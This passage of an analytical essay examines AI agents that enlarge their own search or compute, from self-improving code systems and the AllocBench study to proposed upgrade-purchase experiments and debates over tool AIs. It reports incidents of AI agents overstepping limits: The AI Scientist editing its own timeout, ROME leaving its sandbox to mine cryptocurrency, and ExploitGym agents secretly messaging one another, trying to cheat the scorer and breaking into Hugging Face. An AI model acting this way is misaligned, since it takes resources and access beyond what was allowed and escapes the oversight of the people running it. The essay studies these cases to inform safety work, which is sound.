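In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short program that asked a language model for better versions of a piece of code, scored them and returned the best. The researchers then had the program improve its own code, without changing the language model, and judged each new version by how well it improved other programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a related loop for problems where a computer can score the solutions.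 Language models propose changes to a program, and the best-scoring programs become starting points for further proposals.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that edits its own code. Unlike Schmidhuber's theoretical machine, it doesn't have to prove that a change is an improvement. It makes the change and tests it, in a loop with four steps:

1. The system picks a "parent" from an archive of earlier agents.
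2. The parent writes a modified version of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if it qualifies, and discards it otherwise.

The archive matters because a change may become useful only after further changes. The shortsighted agent described earlier rejected two upgrades because neither was worth anything alone. A system that keeps many versions can build on the first upgrade before it becomes useful.

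The Darwin Gödel Machine went from solving 14.2 percent to 30.7 percent of the programming tasks in Polyglot after 80 rounds. One limitation was that it relied on a fixed procedure, written by people, for examining past results and choosing what the agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which the agent can also rewrite that procedure.

Each of these "hyperagents" is a single program, with one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts. The modifying part receives the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. The system can improve its instructions, tools, memory and methods, but not the underlying language model, which is frozen.

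The new system improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on Polyglot, a gain similar to the original's. Zhang and colleagues also ran it for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing the reward that a simulated robot learns from. They ran each version five times, and the table gives the median scores on new test tasks, where higher is better.

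| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Full system, but the modifying part cannot change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Full system without the archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Original, with improvement procedure adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates the improvement in judgment. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so some of the early progress came from fixing that. The full system still beat an existing human-designed reviewing agent, which scored 0.630. Its lead over the hand-adapted version was too small and variable to be statistically significant.

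In the test without the archive, each new agent replaced the previous one even if it was worse. The poor result shows that keeping earlier agents helps, but not whether a large archive is better than keeping only the best agent so far.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at making improvements in general. They used modifying parts that had developed during the paper-review and robot experiments to build agents that grade solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. The original modifying part made little or no progress in 50 rounds, while the ones from the earlier experiments produced much better graders. The changes that helped included a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance. An agent that can reuse such upgrades in a new field has more future tasks in which they can make up for the compute spent developing them.

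That cost can be large. In paper review, the system first tested each new agent on 10 papers and gave promising ones 90 more. If every round produced one promising agent, 100 rounds would require 10,000 predictions for this testing alone, and the robot task would require up to 600 training runs. As a rough example, suppose the run that improved the Polyglot agent cost $1,000, each solved task was worth $1, and attempts cost the same before and after. The improved agent solves about 18 more tasks per hundred, so it would take almost 5,500 tasks to recover the $1,000, and a user with only 100 tasks would be better off keeping the original agent.

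Other successors change different parts of the loop. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This could favour an agent that is mediocre at the task but a good starting point for improvements. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, so it needs no separate period of self-improvement beforehand.

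These experiments support the claim that useful search upgrades exist and that AI systems can find them. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent would choose to do. Zhang and colleagues told their system to modify itself, supplied the computation and gave it credit for every increase in its score. No score counted as good enough, and the system stopped when it ran out of rounds. It was therefore closer to a maximizer under a hard cap than to an agent with a modest goal. Cases in which agents take resources without being told to are better evidence of what they seek.

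### Choosing which tools to build

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studied a decision much closer to spending resources on a search upgrade. A model faces 60 mathematics problems from eight families, one after another, and can write at most three scripts. It can reuse a script on every later problem from the same family. The problems are almost impossible for the models to solve without a script.

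Three of the families are common and appear about 17 times each on average. The other five appear about twice each. The model isn't told in advance which families are common, so it should usually skip the first problem from a family and write a script only if the family comes up again. Skipping loses one point per family. If the model skips one problem from each common family and then writes scripts for all three, it solves about 48 problems. If it uses one of its three scripts on a rare family instead, it solves only about 34.

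Wang and Xu presented the same sequences in four ways. In the simplest, the model saw coloured balls and decided which colours to keep. In the second, it saw the real problems but only had to say "keep" or "pass". In the third, it had to write code to keep a family, but got credit whether or not the code worked. In the last, it had to write scripts that solved the problems. The table shows how many of each model's commitments came the first time it saw a family or colour.

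| Model | Coloured balls | Real problems, no code | Code required | Working scripts required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited when drawing coloured balls, but almost always committed at once when they needed working scripts. Their written reasoning also changed. With the balls, Opus discussed how often each colour had appeared and how many draws remained. With scripts, it first said it would write one for the problem, and mentioned the budget only when the budget had nearly run out.

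Wang and Xu also ran a variant with a stated price for building. The models' choices changed with the price in the abstract game, but not when the models had to write code. An agent that can explain why a tool isn't worth its price may therefore build it anyway. If a developer relies on high costs to keep such an agent from upgrading itself, asking the agent what it would do is a poor test of whether those costs will deter it.

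Wang and Xu trained an open Qwen model on the abstract game to wait before committing, and its rate of immediate commitments fell from 74 to 6 percent. The model was just as patient when they replaced the balls with coins or arrows, but it was no more selective about writing scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 39 percent when code was required suggests that this failure isn't inevitable, although Sol lost its restraint when its scripts had to work.

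These results don't show that the models wanted more powerful tools. The instructions offered them scripts, and writing one was the only practical way to earn points. No score counted as enough, and the number of problems was always 60. The models may have just been too eager to finish the problem in front of them.

### An experiment with an upgrade for sale

A more direct experiment would give an agent a bounded task and offer to sell it an upgrade, varying the upgrade's price and the number of tasks still to come. The purchasing program could receive the same payment for any safe bracket under $5 and pay a small fee for each offer it checked. The researchers could then offer to sell it a tool that reduced the fee, and tell it how many orders remained.

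The stopping problem from earlier gives a prediction for each kind of limit. Suppose options are worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and getting the upgrade subtracts 5 from an agent's payoff. For the first two agents in the table, the upgrade reduces the penalty for examining an option from 0.02 to 0.005. The third agent has no penalty but can examine at most 10 options, which the upgrade raises to 20. The fourth has neither a penalty nor a cap, so the upgrade doesn't help it.

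| Agent | Gain per task | Tasks needed to recover the price | What it does after the upgrade if it finds an option worth 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-set threshold | 0.1 | 50 | Rejects it and keeps looking |
| Fixed target of 0.8 | 0.075 | 67 | Accepts it |
| Hard cap | 0.043 | 116 | Examines all 20 options, then takes the best |
| Fixed target of 0.8, free search | 0 | Never | Accepts it |

With 60 tasks ahead, only the agent with the cost-set threshold should buy the upgrade, but with 200, the first three agents should all buy it. A purchase alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has become more ambitious, so the researchers would also have to watch what it accepts afterwards. If the agent with free search keeps buying upgrades that do nothing for it, that would be evidence of a tendency that its task can't explain.

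They would need to separate this from a habit of accepting whatever is on offer. One way is to sell a useless tool at the same price and see whether the agent buys it just as often. They could also vary how the agent learns about the upgrade. Some agents could receive a direct offer, others could find the upgrade listed in the software's documentation, and the rest could have the means to build it but no mention of it. If an agent buys only after a direct offer, that shows it will accept an upgrade but not that it will look for one.

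The AllocBench results suggest that the agent should have to install or build the tool, since its answers to hypothetical questions might not match its behaviour. The experiment should also last for hundreds of tasks, because models in BioBlue sometimes kept to their targets for dozens of turns before they failed. An agent that buys nothing in its first 40 orders might still buy something later.

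Another version could test Armstrong's argument about satisficers. The researchers could offer the agent two helpers at the same price, one that stops at the first safe bracket under $5 and one that searches for the lowest price on the market. Both would meet the target, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either. If agents regularly chose the second helper, a fixed target would be weak protection even when the agent itself had kept to it.

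## Recorded cases of agents extending their budgets, and developers who extend them

Hyperagents and similar systems enlarge their search because researchers tell them to. In a few recorded cases, an agent exceeded a time limit or took computing power without being told to. What each case shows depends on whether the agent's own search grew, what task the extra effort served and how good the evidence is.

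### A time limit that the agent could edit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes research ideas, writes and runs code to test them, and writes up the results. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When an experiment exceeded the limit, the system edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising incidents from AI research, includes the developers' account, in which the system changed a two-hour limit to four hours.

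The AI Scientist tried to enlarge its own search when it edited code to get more time for its experiments, which it uses to find out which ideas work. The extra time also served the task its developers had given it. The evidence is good because the developers reported the incident themselves and code edits leave a record.

It's less clear why the system did it. Suppose an experiment needs three hours and the limit is two. The system can try to cut the running time by a third, which may take several attempts and still fail, or it can raise the limit by changing one number. If the system isn't penalized for running time, it has no reason to choose the harder fix. Programmers often respond to a timeout by raising it, so the language model may have learned to do the same from their code. The edit doesn't show that the system would seek more computation in other situations.

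The developers meant the two hours as a hard cap, but the system could edit it. If the computer running the experiments had enforced the limit separately, it would have stopped them after two hours regardless of any change to the code. Similarly, the purchasing program can't get around a limit of ten inquiries that the manufacturer's account enforces, but it might change a limit stored in its own settings.

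### Processors diverted to mining

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba described a more alarming case in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team was training ROME, a language model that carries out software tasks by running commands. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. During training, a firewall reported security violations from the training servers.

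The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting. When it compared the alert times with its own logs, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when ROME was running code. The agent had gone beyond its test environment and used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

ROME therefore took computing power, but nothing in the team's account suggests that it used that power to search. The immediate effect of the mining was to take computation away from training. The team describes no plan to rent servers with the money from mining, and no such purchase, though an agent could in principle do this. An agent that wanted to do better at its tasks could have used the processors more directly, by making more attempts.

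The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. It states that ROME mined cryptocurrency without being prompted to and that the tasks didn't require it, and it gives no motive. The phrase recalls Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but it isn't evidence that ROME mined to complete its tasks.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described the mining as a "side hustle" and noted that cryptocurrency could let agents set up their own businesses. The article doesn't claim that ROME was seeking computation for its tasks, and the paper wouldn't support that claim. The logs are good evidence that the agent's actions led to the mining, but weak evidence about what the mining was for, if anything. Training can strengthen a useless habit that happens to accompany successful attempts.

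### A search shared by more than a thousand agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. An agent passes a task by retrieving a particular piece of data from a target program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

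These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

Each agent had a narrow goal with a fixed target, since passing a task once was enough. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and an agent that can't reach its target has no reason to stop searching. Instead of lowering the target, as Simon's house seller would eventually lower the price, many of these agents widened the search to include ways of cheating the automatic scorer. OpenAI describes the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved as "highly persistent".

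The agents also seem to have misjudged what would count as success. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the data they needed to pass, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for a way around that check. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could probably have passed as soon as they could produce the data. Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips has a similar problem.

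METR doesn't describe any agent raising its own computing allowance, though many of the transcripts were already millions of tokens long. Instead, the agents' combined search grew. Suppose a thousand purchasing programs can each make ten inquiries. A program working alone gets the best of ten offers, but if the programs share their notes, they can all use the best of ten thousand without anyone raising a program's limit.

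The notes also lasted longer than the agents' attention to any one problem. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, another agent with the same task found the board. The first agent shared a file of its findings, and the newcomer became its designated successor. OpenAI had launched both agents, so the first could pass on its work without building anything. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the successor.

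Some agents recruited others that had little budget left. The recruits ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might help the group. An agent about to run out of time has less to lose by helping, so a cap on each agent may have made such recruits easier to find. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, which could help explain why they took on this work.

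According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, OpenAI staff had earlier wiped the agents' message board by accident while dealing with a server outage, before they knew the board existed. Within two days, the agents had found another way to communicate.

METR concluded that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. But it had trouble telling how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents hadn't found a general way to cheat the scorer by July 13, when the period METR studied ended. Activity had fallen sharply after many runs stopped at about the same time on July 12, including those of the agents coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but it thinks the lack of useful results also contributed to the decline in activity.

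The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, so they show much more about motive than the ROME logs do. The agents mostly wanted to pass their tasks and help other agents pass theirs, and they used extra search to do that. The main weakness of the evidence is that there was so much of it that METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while.

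### How common such cases are

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases, the agent did both. Neither score measures whether the agent was trying to get more time or computation, so the totals don't show how many cases involved an agent extending its budget.

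Even a count of those cases wouldn't show how often agents behave this way. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's share, almost half, may reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

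METR's collection of incidents would also leave out the most ordinary ways for an agent to enlarge its search. Suppose a user lets an agent decide how long to reason or how many helpers to start, and the agent uses ten times as much computation as it did last month. The agent hasn't acted against the user's intention, so METR would have no incident to record, but it might now choose much more extreme plans.

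### When people raise the limit

Developers and users can also enlarge an agent's search. METR's investigation at OpenAI is a small example. The agents that read the transcripts for METR could at first use 40 million tokens a minute. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in free computing credits over the six days.

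The investigators asked for a higher cap on the agents' budget because they had a lot to read, little time, and free computation. Nobody had to ask whether the agents wanted it. Even an agent that would decline to upgrade itself for fear of ending up with different goals has no say in a decision like this.

A person can also extend a search by encouraging the agent to continue. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem in August 2026, after 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the work mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going".

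In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition will push people to give AI systems more control over their own computation. The essay responds to the proposal that developers should build only "tool AIs", which give people information and let them decide what to do. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

Part of Gwern's argument is that a firm can go faster by removing the person who must approve each of its trading system's decisions. That person is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing them.

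The rest concerns intelligence. A system can do better with the same resources if it chooses which data to examine, which parts of a problem to work on and when to stop. An experiment that can stop once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the observations a fixed design would use. An agent in the earlier stopping problem also does better if it can decide after each draw whether to continue.

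Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Current models often lack that judgment. The models in AllocBench used up their scripts too early, and longer reasoning often failed to improve answers. Much of a language model's ability also comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which doesn't require it to choose its own computations.

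Gwern's argument also supports letting a system control its search more directly than it supports enlarging that search. A system that stops at the right time may use less computation, as adaptive best-of-N sampling did. But once the system decides how much to search, it can search more when computation gets cheaper, without anyone changing a setting. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to such systems, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

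### Services with limited jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that researchers usually imagine a superintelligent system as a single rational agent because they have borrowed an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposes instead that many AI services working together can provide a high level of general ability. The forum LessWrong defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

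The manufacturer might use three services instead of one purchasing program: one to collect ten offers, another to check the suppliers' safety records and a third to place the order. Each would finish when it had delivered its result. None would have a continuing goal of finding cheap brackets, so a faster processor would not help any of them once its job was done.

This removes a reason for the services to enlarge their own search, but the manufacturer may still want a larger one, and next month it could ask the first service for ten thousand offers. Drexler also treats AI research and development as work that services can do, so a collection of bounded services could produce more powerful ones. He and Gwern therefore disagree mainly about whether the systems themselves need to be agents that control the growth of search, and less about whether search will grow.

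The Hugging Face incident suggests that assigning small jobs isn't enough to get the kind of system Drexler describes. Each agent had a single task, and OpenAI intended the agents to be separate. Once they could communicate, they took on a much larger project that lasted for days. A developer who relies on bounded services has to limit both what each service can do and what the services can pass to one another.

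### How fast developers are improving the search

Developers have increased inference budgets while making other improvements. Epoch AI compared ways to fit the trend in AI capabilities. On three of its four measures, the best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so these trends can't show how much of the gain came from extra inference compute.

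The best recent evidence about a single developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists how the estimate changes under different analyses.

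| Analysis | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, mainly by helping Anthropic's staff do research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An agent that runs on Anthropic's models can therefore get a better planner more often than before, whether or not it would have looked for one.

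AI help may also give developers a reason to buy more computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Research compute is what a developer uses to test ideas. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute. In this model, tripling the rate of progress with the same research compute takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute doubles, it takes about 4.2 times as much.

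The model also shows why a developer would want to increase both. After labour has grown 7.4-fold, a little extra research compute adds three times as much progress as it did before, because more ideas are waiting to be tested. Tadepalli argues that this gave Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for that expansion reduces AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half.

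Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation but attributes more to AI. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Better methods are only one source of better models, so she estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and research compute matter equally, that requires roughly four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times as much because new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. Her calculation doesn't include the faster growth in research compute that Tadepalli expects.

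Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving capabilities. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, so staff still have to take part in producing each better model.

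Tadepalli concludes that the importance of research compute is a reason to restrict it by regulation. Such regulations would limit the developer as well as its agents, but a developer that caps its own agents can raise the cap whenever a larger search becomes worth paying for.
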